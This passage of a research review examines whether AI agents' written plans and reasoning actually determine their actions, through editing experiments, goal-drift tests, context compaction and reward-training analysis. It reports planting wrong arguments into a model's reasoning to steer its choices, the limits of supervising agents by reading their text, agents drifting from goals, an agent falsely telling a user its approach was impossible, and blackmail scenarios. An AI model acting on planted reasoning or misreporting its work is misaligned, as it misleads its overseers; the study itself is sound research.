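A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so most of the effect came from what the added sentence said. The influence fell as the model became more certain, but a single sentence still overturned most decisions that seemed almost settled. However, it is easy to influence a model this way, because the sentence names the move and the model only has to repeat it.

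The model usually settled on its move about halfway through its reasoning. It stated its choice explicitly in 753 decisions, and in nearly all of them its preference had stabilized before the statement, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). So a sentence like "I'll go left" usually reports a preference the model had already formed. The reasoning before that sentence may still have produced the preference.

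### Text that controls a decision without improving it

Some models that drive cars or control robots write out their reasoning before they act. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, trained on driving data from the carmaker Li Auto. The model had two tasks, choosing a direction and plotting a path to a target. The team kept the camera images the same and changed the reasoning.

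| Reasoning before the decision | Direction score (F1, higher is better) | Average path error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.1 | 1.83 m |
| A fixed text that didn't fit the scene | 11.8 | 2.00 m |
| The model's own, with direction words inverted | 16.8 | 1.88 m |

The wrong text ruined the model's choice of direction but made its path only 3% to 9% worse. One likely reason is that the written reasoning can contain the direction itself, while the model has to work out the series of positions in a path from the images.

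The inverted version does not fully rule out simple word matching, although Lin and colleagues argue that it does because it leaves the rest of the reasoning intact. If the reasoning contains "turn left" and the model copies the word "left" into its answer, inverting the direction words would produce the same collapse.

They also measured how much the reasoning contributed to the model's confidence in the correct decision d. With v for the images, p for the prompt, r for the reasoning and r̃ for padding of the same length, the measure is:

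c = log P(d | v, p, r) − log P(d | v, p, r̃)

The correct answer's log-probability was higher with the real reasoning than with padding, by an average of 1.81 for directions and 0.09 for paths. If the logarithms are natural, the real reasoning made the correct direction about six times as likely as padding did, but the correct path only about 9% more likely.

Although the text strongly influenced the model's choice of direction, the model could choose well without it. The version that reasoned first scored 72.1, slightly below the version that gave no reasoning (73.5) and the one that chose first and explained afterwards (74.5). These versions also differed in training, so the order of the text may not account for the whole difference. Still, a written plan can determine what an agent does even when the agent would have acted just as well without it.

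### Comparing removed text with neutral filler

The simplest test is to delete the reasoning and see whether the model's actions change. But deletion also changes the format, and a model that normally reasons before acting may behave strangely when it has to act without reasoning first.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow group conversations and decide at each point whether to speak. Without reasoning, the model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning. Removing the reasoning therefore makes the model more likely to speak, regardless of what the reasoning contained.

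To separate the two effects, Mendi and Bent compared decisions after the full reasoning with decisions under two changes:

| Change to the reasoning | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Cut off halfway | 27.7% |
| Replaced with neutral text of the same length | 40.3% |

Much of the effect in both rows must come from disrupting the format, because the filler had no relevant content and almost all the changes went toward speaking, the model's default when it doesn't reason. Neither number alone, then, shows that the model depends heavily on its reasoning. The difference between the rows, 12.6 percentage points, is a better measure of the content's effect, because it shows how many more decisions stay the same when the model keeps half of its real reasoning.

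That figure may be too low for the reasoning as a whole. A probe could barely predict the decision from the model's internal activity three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but could predict it almost perfectly at the end. The second half of the reasoning, which both changes removed, may therefore contain most of what influences the decision.

Mouseli and Moayedi used a similar control in their file system and got a much clearer result. When Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a file without reasoning, the file was locked 49% of the time. The rate was 47% when a row of dots of the same length replaced the reasoning, and 6% when the model used its own reasoning. In this task, nearly all the benefit came from the content of the reasoning.

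Swapping one real piece of reasoning for another provides stronger evidence than deleting reasoning, because the model still gets normal-looking text, which mostly avoids the format problem.

### How edits can mislead

Even a well-formed edit can exaggerate or understate a text's influence. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B puzzles that required looking up a chain of made-up facts and stating each step. When they changed a stated step and let the model continue, it gave the answer implied by the change in 88.2% of cases. They then left the text alone and replaced only the model's internal activity at that step with activity from a run where the step had a different result. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases.

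They conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its stated steps. But part of the gap may come from the second method. When they used it to alter the puzzle's original fact, which the correct answer depends on, the answer changed as predicted in only 83% of cases. The puzzles also involved no tools or actions.

*Thought Branches* (2025) found that editing a model's reasoning can understate how much that reasoning affects its actions. In scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail or report wrongdoing, inserting sentences that researchers wrote or borrowed from other reasoning had fairly small effects. Alternatives that the model generated at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behavior entirely. A model may correct an unnatural sentence, so an edit with no effect is weak evidence that the original text had no effect.

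The effect of an edit also depends on what it changes. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) compared seven ways to corrupt the written reasoning of a robot-control model and found that swapping object names did the most damage.

### Resistance to wrong reasoning

An agent that follows what it writes seems possible to supervise, but it will also do the wrong thing when what it writes is wrong. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied bug-fixing plans) tested how training changes this in ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores.

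The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a choice of two actions in each of 400 situations, one from an expert and one from the model's own earlier attempts. In the first condition, the model reasoned freely before choosing. In the second, it chose without reasoning. In the third, the researchers inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action, as though the model had written it, and asked only for the final choice. They ran all three conditions on the original model and on a version trained to pick the expert's action.

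| Condition and choice | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning, expert action | 45.0% | 86.5% |
| No reasoning, expert action | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Inserted wrong argument, expert action | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Inserted wrong argument, action it favored | 81.75% | 28.25% |

The last two rows don't add up to 100%, because the model had to write out its action and sometimes gave neither of the two.

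The original model's own reasoning didn't help it choose the right action, but an inserted argument largely determined its choice. After training, the model followed the wrong argument far less often, probably because it was already better at identifying the right action, as its score of 80.75% without any reasoning suggests. In the grid world, an added sentence also had less influence when the model already strongly preferred another move.

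The trained model chose the expert action 5.75 points more often with its own reasoning than without it. The paper treats this as evidence that the reasoning affects the choice. But it has no condition that replaces the reasoning with filler text, so some of the gain could come from the format.

Training reduced how often the model did what the inserted text recommended from 82% to 28%. That is a clear improvement for someone who wants good actions, but less clearly one for someone who supervises the agent by reading its text. In the other 72% of cases, a supervisor who read the trained model's text would have expected the wrong action.

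The same tension applies to the database plan. Suppose the plan contains the line "A backup already exists, so run the migration", but there is no backup. An agent that the text fully controls will run the migration and may destroy data. An agent that also uses its own judgment may check the disk and make a backup first. But it could also skip a backup that the plan requires, if it judges the backup unnecessary.

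The experiment doesn't show how far the trained model's independence extends. All the inserted arguments were wrong, so the model may still follow correct ones, and it may still act on what it writes itself. The model also had no chance to write an objection. An agent that wrote "that argument is wrong, because the pan is already clean" and then chose the expert action would be resisting bad reasoning while acting on its own stated reasoning. Such open revision gives a supervisor accurate text to read.

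*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) contradicted the first step of the reasoning in an agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, let the model continue writing, and compared the final answers with and without the change. The answer stayed essentially the same in 96% of science questions and 92% of general-knowledge questions, but only 20% of mathematical ones. Khanzadeh calls the reasoning "Reasoning Theater" when the answer doesn't change. But the paper also reports that the model often detected the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. If it wrote down the correction, the final answer agreed with the text apart from the planted sentence.

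The evidence is also limited, because the paper describes a set of 500 questions but bases its overall rate on 30 pieces of reasoning, and it measures answers instead of actions. The difference between subjects is still plausible, since a model can recall without reasoning that humans are warming the climate, but usually has to work through a calculation.

### From the next action to a whole plan

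Nearly all of these experiments measure a single decision made right after the text, whereas a plan has to guide a series of actions. By step eight, the agent's context also contains the results of earlier actions and, in a ReAct loop, a new thought before each action. The plan can influence the eighth action directly or by shaping those thoughts.

There is much less evidence on this longer-term effect. The bug-fixing experiments that removed, shortened or reordered a standing plan are the closest to a direct test. They show that such a plan can change what an agent does many steps later, though the size of the effect varies greatly between models. But developers, not the agents, wrote those plans, and the experiments measured only broad phases of the agents' work.

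*ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that wrote no reasoning, agents that planned only at the first step, and agents that wrote a thought before every action. The table shows how many ALFWorld tasks each type of agent completed.

| Model | No reasoning | Plan at the first step | Thought before every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.3% | 59.0% | 53.0% |
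| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 30.6% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 81.3% |

These models are old, but the gains of 9 to 28 points suggest that a plan can have a lasting effect when the agent writes nothing else. The effect depends on the task. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, writing a plan at the start raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate only from 14.2% to 14.7%, while writing a thought before every action raised it to 27.5%. Kim and colleagues measured success and had no filler condition, so the gains don't show that the agents carried out the steps they had planned.

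Oota and colleagues, by contrast, found that having a plan in the context changed success by less than five points. Their agents wrote a thought before each action whether or not they had a plan. This may explain the difference, because a plan could matter a lot to an agent that otherwise acts without reasoning but much less to one that already reasons before each action.

The file-system experiments support this explanation. Mouseli and Moayedi varied whether an agent could still see its reasoning from earlier turns. When Qwen3-8B did not reason before each action, keeping the earlier reasoning visible reduced violations from about 5 to 1 per 100 decisions. When it did reason before each action, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the share of attempts that broke the rule by only half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. In episodes twice as long, the reduction was 2.8 points,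 so earlier reasoning may matter more as a task goes on.

Old notes can also be harmful once circumstances change. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly listed a file as unlocked, and the background job then locked it. Without current reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when it could see its notes and in 10 when it couldn't. With both notes and current reasoning, it moved the file in 21.

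These notes mostly recorded facts about files, and agents might treat a plan differently. But if new reasoning generally affects agents' actions more than old text does, that would help explain how they can act on almost every thought they write and still lose track of their plans.

A direct test would edit one step of an agent's own plan and then let the agent finish the task. *ReplayRCA* (2026) offers a suitable method, although it edits actions instead of plans. It restores a simulated environment to an earlier point, replaces one action, and lets the agent continue five times. It then does the same with the original action, as a placebo, and subtracts the placebo result from the first result. The placebo is necessary because agents often behave differently when they repeat the same task.

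In the database example, a researcher could delete the backup step from the agent's plan and compare the resulting runs with runs that kept the original plan. The written step causes the backups if they stop when it is deleted, but not if the agent makes them equally often in both sets of runs. Repeating the test with the backup as step 2, step 10 and step 30 would show how quickly the plan's effect weakens at later steps.

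## Causes of divergence during execution

Suppose the database agent plans a backup and never makes one. Pages of error messages may have crowded out the plan before the backup step, or the disk may have been full. The agent may have decided to make the backup but written a command that did something else. Or it may have noticed that the data was at risk and responded badly. Each of these causes can result in the same missing backup in the trace, but they need different remedies. Habits learned in training can also cause the omission, though they exist before the run begins.

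### Distance from the plan

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how quickly a plan's effect on the model shrinks as outputs and errors pile up after it. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to write a plan early in each of 80 ALFWorld tasks and let it continue. They then replayed the same thoughts, actions and results without the plan and the request for it, and compared the model's internal activity just before each action:

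contrast = 1 − cos(h₁, h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are lists of numbers that describe the model's activity with and without the plan. If the plan made no difference, the contrast would be 0. It averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second.

The plan can still influence the model after the first action, because the model's thoughts may restate parts of it and those thoughts stay in both versions of the history. The shrinking contrast therefore doesn't mean that the model forgot its plan. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the contrast grew over the run instead.

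*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether distance alone causes the problem, in which case meaningless filler would do as much harm as real history. The agents managed a simulated stock portfolio, with a lasting goal of minimizing emissions. They first had to pursue profit for 2 to 64 rounds, then return to the lasting goal and sell their high-emission stocks. A goal is looser than a plan, but the instruction to sell works much like a planned step.

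Most agents drifted further from the lasting goal after a longer profit phase. When the researchers replaced that phase with an equally long run of one repeated token, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead cleared the history and left the portfolio unchanged, drift no longer rose with the length of the phase. The agents seem to have been continuing the pattern of their own earlier actions, which a long history makes stronger. They also drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones.

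*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) found a similar effect in a task that requires no planning. On each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number in a list and add it to a running total. Models that were nearly perfect on the first turn became less accurate as the turns went on. The researchers edited the history to contain more or fewer mistakes. Even with no mistakes in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length did some harm. Each increase in past mistakes lowered accuracy further. Reasoning models were not affected by earlier mistakes.

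Shortening the context may not help. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly small or old models on synthetic tasks, varying the amount of visible history at each number of steps. Each time the number of steps doubled, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 with the full history and by 0.69 with a shortened one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not context length, causes the decline. But shortening the history also removed the model's own earlier work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

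Long outputs can also make a partly finished step look finished. In an example from *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents as their context grows, an agent fetched the first 100 products in a catalog, found no match, and concluded that the whole catalog contained none.

Newer models resist drift much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stock-trading test and found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any model except the old GPT-4o mini, even though messages in the simulation urged the agents to abandon their goal. However, several of the newer models kept drifting when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. After the longest of these runs, most of them recognized the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the stocks already held.

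Evidence from long coding runs is also fairly reassuring. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents spent hours building browser games, making around a thousand model calls per game. A model judge sampled operations from each quarter of the run and checked them against the agent's initial plan. On the largest games, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% throughout, while GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 100% in the first half to 91.4% in the last quarter. Nearly all of the off-plan work still served the goal, and it had typically been approved after the agent wrote the plan.

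But the judge scored only the operations the agent performed, so skipping a planned test would not lower the score. The stock-trading results suggest that such omissions are the error to expect.

An agent may skip a planned backup because the plan is too far back in its context. To test this, a researcher could restore the run to just before the migration and insert either the plan again or filler of the same length. If the agent makes the backup only when the plan is inserted, distance is the likely cause. The periodic reminders given to bug-fixing agents were a rougher version of this test, with no filler for comparison.

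### When the software shortens the history

When an agent's history no longer fits in the context window, the harness replaces the older part with something shorter, usually a summary written by the model. Developers call this compaction, and it can remove a decision from the context completely.

In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) studied a session in which a user wanted text copied from a terminal program to have no stray spaces or line breaks. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, decided in its reasoning to intercept the program's copy function, but its context was compacted before it had written any of the code. After the compaction, it built a workaround and told the user that its original approach was impossible.

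The researchers restarted the session from just before the compaction and changed only how the software shortened the history:

| Model | What the agent kept | Runs that followed the original approach |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Full history | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | All visible messages and a short record of each tool call | 24 of 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | The harness's default summary | 13 of 35 |
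| Qwen3.8-27B | A digest of mostly recent messages | 12 of 35 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | All visible messages and a short record of each tool call | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | The harness's default summary | 0 of 20 |

In every summary, GPT-6.1 Terra described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no way to intercept the copy function. An agent relying on these summaries had no reason to continue with the original approach.

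The size of the effect may be unusual. All the runs come from one session, which the researchers chose because compaction had gone wrong in it. They also designed the method that did best. The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which the default summarizer doesn't receive. A plan in a visible message would be more likely to survive compaction.

Saving the plan may not be enough if the agent loses the record of its actions. In a test by Mehta and Datta, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of ALFWorld runs with its full history and 22.0% when the software kept only the instructions and the last four messages. Keeping the plan along with that shortened history gave 20.7%. The figures are rough and have no error estimates, but the result makes sense because an agent with a plan and no record of its actions can't easily tell which step comes next.

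Agents that lose part of their history may repeat work. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed, leaving agents with only a fragment of their history. They redid finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Being able to look things up again doesn't fully solve this. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), success fell as the context budget shrank, even though agents could query the same information again.

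### A world that differs from the plan

An agent may discover while carrying out a plan that one of the plan's assumptions is false. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used software that identifies an assumption behind a successful run, changes the environment so that the assumption fails, and checks that the task is still solvable. Agents did substantially worse on the changed tasks. They often came across evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause and revise their approach.

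Unexpected events can make an agent follow its plan too closely as well as too loosely. *STT-Arena* (2026), which tests tool use in changing environments, found that agents often kept to the plan they had made before a change and repeated nearly the same calls. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives an example in which someone renames a table's columns and the agent keeps writing queries for the old names because it doesn't check them again. A metric that compares the plan with the execution trace could give this agent a perfect score.

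The world can also change in the seconds between a thought and the action that follows it. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, studied this in agents that operate screens. They record four events: the environment changes, the agent receives an observation, it commits to an action, and the application receives that action. This gives them four ways to fail:

- **Missed:** the relevant information disappears before the agent observes it.
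- **Stale:** newer information is available before the agent commits, but it acts on an older observation.
- **Invalidated:** the action is right when the agent commits to it and wrong when it arrives.
- **Late:** the action arrives after the deadline.

To separate these problems from ordinary incompetence, Chen and Wang ran the same tasks in three conditions. In "Paused", the screen stays fixed while the agent thinks. In "Replay", the agent sees the screen change, but an action that suited the first screen still counts. In "Live", the action has to be right when it arrives. An agent that succeeds in Replay but fails in Live can choose a suitable action and cope with changing images, so it must be failing because the task changes before its action arrives.

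In one task, the agent had to click a moving balloon. Its success rate was 100% in Paused and Replay and 0% in Live, where its clicks met the deadline but landed where the balloon had been. When the researchers kept the timing the same but took the coordinates from the latest image, every click hit.

Thinking again didn't always help, because it took more time. The table shows Qwen3.8-27B's success rate for each of three responses to a change on the screen.

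| Change on the screen | Keep the original action | Run the model again | Update only the position or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves at 2 pixels per second | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Balloon moves at 4 pixels per second | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Login code changes once | 0% | 98% | 100% |

Updating works when the intention is still right and only a detail is out of date. In another task, a trading signal reversed while the agent was thinking, so the agent had to make a new decision, not just update the coordinates.

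An agent may miss a balloon because the screen changed or because it turned its intention into the wrong coordinates. Phone agents' missed taps look similar, but those agents were choosing actions for fixed screenshots, so a changing screen could not have caused them. Freezing the screen in the balloon task separates the two causes, since only coordinate errors remain. The equivalent test for the database agent would be to restore the database and disk to the state the plan assumed. If the agent then makes the backup, the unexpected state was probably why it didn't make one before.

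### The right judgment and the wrong call

An agent can also issue an unsuitable tool call even when it has the information it needs and its environment hasn't changed. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* looked for where this happens inside four small open models.

The researchers first had each model answer every question ten times without tools. If the model was right all ten times, they counted a tool as unnecessary for that model on that question, and otherwise as necessary. They then offered the model a calculator for arithmetic questions or a search tool for factual ones and recorded whether it called the tool. Depending on the model, it either called an unnecessary tool or didn't call a necessary one on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones.

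These rates combine two different errors. Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate on arithmetic was 41.7%, but nearly all of that came from using the calculator for sums it could do alone, which wastes a little time. Llama-3.2-3B's rate was 54.0%, mostly from answering without a calculator when it needed one.

To find out where the mismatch arose, the researchers trained two probes on the models' internal activity. Each probe computes

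p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activity at one layer and one word of the question, w and b are numbers fitted in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. One probe predicts whether the model needs the tool, and the other predicts whether it will call it. At the point where the model is about to start its answer, the two sets of weights w were nearly perpendicular, so activity that indicated a need for the tool did little to indicate a call.

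The researchers then compared the first probe's prediction with what the model did. In most mismatches, the probe had correctly identified whether the model needed the tool, but the model acted against that prediction. They conclude that most of the error arises between judgment and action.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The researchers fitted the probe to the correct answers about tool need, which gives it an advantage over the model's behavior. A probe may also detect that a calculation looks long without the model having judged that it needs help. Still, the models contained useful information that they weren't using well, whether or not it amounted to a judgment. When the researchers used the probe to force or block tool calls on new questions, Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate on arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

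*From Knowing to Acting* compared models' tool calls with judgments they had put into words, which are closer to stated plans than encoded judgments are. On 398 tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5 correctly said that no tool was needed in 94% of cases, but it refrained from calling one in only 59%. The model gave its judgments in a separate run, so it wasn't abandoning a plan it could see when it acted.

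The clearest sign of a translation error is that the agent states a correct intention and then immediately makes a call that does something else. To test for this, a researcher could freeze the environment and let the agent choose from a list of valid commands. If the agent intends to "back up the database" and now chooses the right command, its difficulty was in writing the command.

### Acting under uncertainty

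Sometimes no single action is clearly right, and the agent has to decide how strongly to respond to a problem it can only partly see. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) separates failures to recognize a problem from failures to handle it. In the study, agents managed an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. They had to infer six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and a supplier's health, from noisy weekly reports. Each week the agent wrote a rationale and placed an order.

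Deb and Krishnan compared each agent's total cost C with the costs of two computer programs. The simple one orders up to a fixed stock level and ignores the reports about the hidden conditions. The reference program reads the same reports as the agent, calculates the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures, and takes the cheapest action. The agent's score is:

skill = (C_simple − C_agent) / (C_simple − C_reference)

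A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the simple program, and 1 means it matched the reference. Neither the agent nor the reference can see the hidden conditions, but the reference knows the exact probabilities that govern the simulation, while the agent gets only a description in words.

The knowing-doing rate is the share of correctly diagnosed problem weeks in which the company still ran out of stock:

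| Model | Hidden problems named | Knowing-doing rate, all runs | Knowing-doing rate, long-lasting problems | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.26 | 0.40 | −0.23 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.24 | 0.34 | −0.13 |

All four models recognized most problems, usually within a week, but their costs differed greatly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 did worse on average than a program that ignored the problems.

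However, the knowing-doing rate is a poor measure of which agents act badly. A shortage may result from an order placed weeks earlier. Shortages were also more common in weeks when the agent had diagnosed a problem than in weeks when it had missed one, probably because severe problems are easier to notice. The rate also doesn't count overspending, which is why Grok 4.5 has the lowest rate despite its negative skill score.

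Individual runs show agents both underreacting and overreacting to disruptions. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a blocked port, then placed no order in a week when its shelves were empty, because it was counting on 104 units in transit that were stuck behind the same blockage. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by locking in freight prices for four weeks, flying in stock, and ordering 80 more units, although it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way.

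Claude Sonnet 5's order matched its rationale, so the decision was at fault, not its execution. Poor control becomes a failure to follow a plan when the agent abandons or adds to an earlier plan, still in force, because of a new worry. A useful test is to tell the agent the true state of the world. If it still responds badly, the failure wasn't caused by misreading the situation.

### The deviations each cause tends to produce

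Most of these studies measured success or accuracy and did not sort deviations by type, so the links below are partly inference.

| Cause | Likely deviation | Example in the database task |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the plan | Skipped step | After fixing a series of errors, the agent runs the migration without returning to the backup |
| Compaction | Silent substitution or repeated work | The summary leaves out the finished backup, so the agent makes another |
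| Changed or unexpected conditions | Silent substitution, or an outdated step carried out as planned | Someone renames a column, and the agent runs the old migration script |
| Translation into a call | Silent substitution | The agent intends a full backup but writes a command that copies only the table definitions |
| Poor control under uncertainty | Unannounced or postponed steps | The agent suspects that the backup is damaged and fills the disk with extra copies |

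## How rewarding only outcomes in training affects the link between plan and action

The link between an agent's plans and its actions may also be weak from the start of a run. One suspected cause is outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers score only the final result, then adjust the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For example, if the tests pass after a migration, the agent earns the same reward whether or not it made the backup it had planned.

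It is less clear how rewarding only outcomes changes the agent over thousands of updates. Mathematically, the link between its plans and its actions could loosen or tighten, and experiments have found examples of both.

### What the training signal contains

Suppose that, for a given task, the model writes plan p with probability π(p) and then takes action a with probability π(a | p). The reward R(a) depends only on the action. The average reward is

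J = Σₚ Σₐ π(p) π(a | p) R(a)

Training moves the model's parameters along the gradient of J, the direction in which average reward rises fastest:

∇J = E[R(a) ∇log π(p) + R(a) ∇log π(a | p)]

Here E is the average over the model's own attempts. The first term changes which plans the model writes, and the second changes which actions follow each plan. R(a) multiplies both terms, and neither term depends on whether a carries out p.

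The overall probability of an action a, summed over plans p, is π(a) = Σₚ π(p) π(a | p). The average reward is Σₐ π(a) R(a), so it depends only on how often the model takes each action. Two models that take the same actions equally often therefore get the same average reward, even if one always does what it planned and the other never does.

Many of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which has the model write a group of responses to each question. For each response, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, is the same for every word in the response, whether in the reasoning or the answer.

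This makes the signal for the reasoning noisy. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) had a model write four pieces of reasoning per question and four answers for each piece, then calculated separate advantages for the reasoning and the answers. The two advantages had opposite signs in about 25% of cases. Good reasoning may have led to a bad answer by chance, so opposite signs don't necessarily mean that the answer contradicted the reasoning. In such a case, standard GRPO would have made the good reasoning less likely. These errors should average out over many samples, but they can slow learning.

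### A toy case with two plans

Suppose the model can write plan A or plan B, which call for actions a and b, and only action a earns a reward of 1. Let q be the probability of writing plan A, α the probability of taking action a after plan A, and β the probability of taking action a after plan B. Then

average reward = qα + (1 − q)β

mismatch = q(1 − α) + (1 − q)β

At first the model writes each plan half the time and follows either one 90% of the time. Training could raise the reward to its maximum in at least two ways:

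| | Start | Model learns the action | Model learns the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes plan B | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| Takes action a after plan A | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Takes action a after plan B | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Average reward | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mismatch | 10% | 30% | 0% |

The model in the middle column always takes action a, whichever plan it writes. It still writes plan B 30% of the time, and in those cases its action contradicts its plan. It receives the same reward as the model in the last column.

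The derivatives of the average reward show how training could reach either result:

- with respect to q: α − β
- with respect to α: q
- with respect to β: 1 − q

The first, the pressure to write the better plan, equals how much the plan changes the probability of action a, which is 0.8 at the start. The last is positive whenever the model sometimes writes plan B, so training also pushes the model to take action a after plan B, which is a mismatch. As β approaches α, the pressure on the plan falls to zero. A model that always takes action a gets the same reward after either plan, so training does not push it to stop writing plan B.

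The final figure of 30% depends on an assumption about learning speeds, and the simplest assumption gives a different result. Suppose the log-odds of each of the three probabilities is a separate parameter, and all three have the same learning rate. The initial gradient of the expected reward is then 0.2 for the plan's parameter and 0.045 for each of the other two. By the time the average reward reaches 0.90, the model writes plan B only about 8% of the time, and mismatch has fallen to about 5%.

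If the plan's parameter learns a tenth as fast as the other two, the model still writes plan B about 32% of the time when the reward reaches 0.98, and mismatch is also about 32%. By then α − β is only about 0.03, so the plan will change very slowly. Outcome rewards therefore loosen the link in this example only if the model learns the right action much faster than it learns to write the right plan. Real language models use the same parameters for plans and actions, so we can't use this example to predict which they learn faster.

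### When writing the plan helps

The pressure α − β also preserves the link between plan and action in some tasks. If the model can't choose well without writing a plan, its actions have to depend on the plan, and the plan has to be good.

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, mathematically model an agent that can either act or think. Thinking changes the agent's internal state but not the world, and earns no reward. They prove that the ordinary improvement step in reinforcement learning makes the agent think rather than act only if its existing behavior would earn more reward from the new internal state than from the old one.

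In Hanna and Corrado's example, an agent must walk along a corridor of ten positions to a goal. Before training, it walks the wrong way in one internal state and the right way in the other. After one round of improvement, it has learned to switch to the better state before walking. After ten rounds, it has learned to walk the right way from either state and no longer switches. Hanna and Corrado prove that a fully optimal agent never thinks in this model, because each thought delays the reward.

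By contrast, an agent that has to write a plan, and isn't penalized for writing one, can keep writing plans and ignore them once they stop being useful. In the toy model, the link between plan and action weakens at this stage.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from nearly the same quantities. It assumes that correct reasoning is more likely than incorrect reasoning to produce a correct answer, and proves that GRPO then makes correct reasoning more likely on average. This corresponds to the pressure α − β on the plan in the toy case. The paper also predicts that the gap between the two likelihoods of a correct answer will widen during training, as correct answers after incorrect reasoning become rarer.

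Rewarding only outcomes doesn't ensure that a model's answers will keep depending on its plans. A correct answer gets the full reward even if the reasoning before it was wrong, so training also makes the model more likely to answer correctly after wrong reasoning. The theorem gives a good reason to expect plans to improve, but only while answers still depend on them.

A third theoretical paper, *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), argues that outcome rewards favor shortcuts over real reasoning. It assumes that a shortcut predicts the reward so well that real reasoning adds almost nothing, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so its relevance depends on how often they hold.

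### Reasoning and answers that come apart

The most direct evidence that rewarding only outcomes weakens the link between plan and action comes from models that answer multiple-choice questions about images and videos. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to further train a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had already learned from written examples of reasoning. MathVista contains mathematical problems with images, and MMVU contains questions about videos.

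| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning consistent with answer, MathVista | 85.2% | 81.3% |
| Reasoning consistent with answer, MMVU | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Accuracy, MathVista | 68.0% | 70.4% |
| Accuracy, MMVU | 61.3% | 60.8% |
| Same answer after shuffling the options, MMVU | 31.4% | 49.8% |

On MathVista, accuracy rose while consistency fell, as the toy case would predict. But the changes were small, and on MMVU both measures fell. GPT-4o mini judged whether the reasoning and answer were consistent. Human experts who checked 50 examples from each benchmark also found a decline, but of only three examples on MathVista and two on MMVU. The reward also included a bonus for correct answers of a certain length, so it wasn't based purely on outcomes.

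The last row shows the opposite trend. In this test, the researchers kept the model's reasoning, shuffled the answer options, and had the model choose again. After GRPO, the model gave the same answer more often, which suggests that its choice depended more on the content of its reasoning. Before GRPO, the reasoning often ended with something like "thus the answer is (C)", and the model may have taken this literally, picking option C even after the shuffle had put a different answer there.

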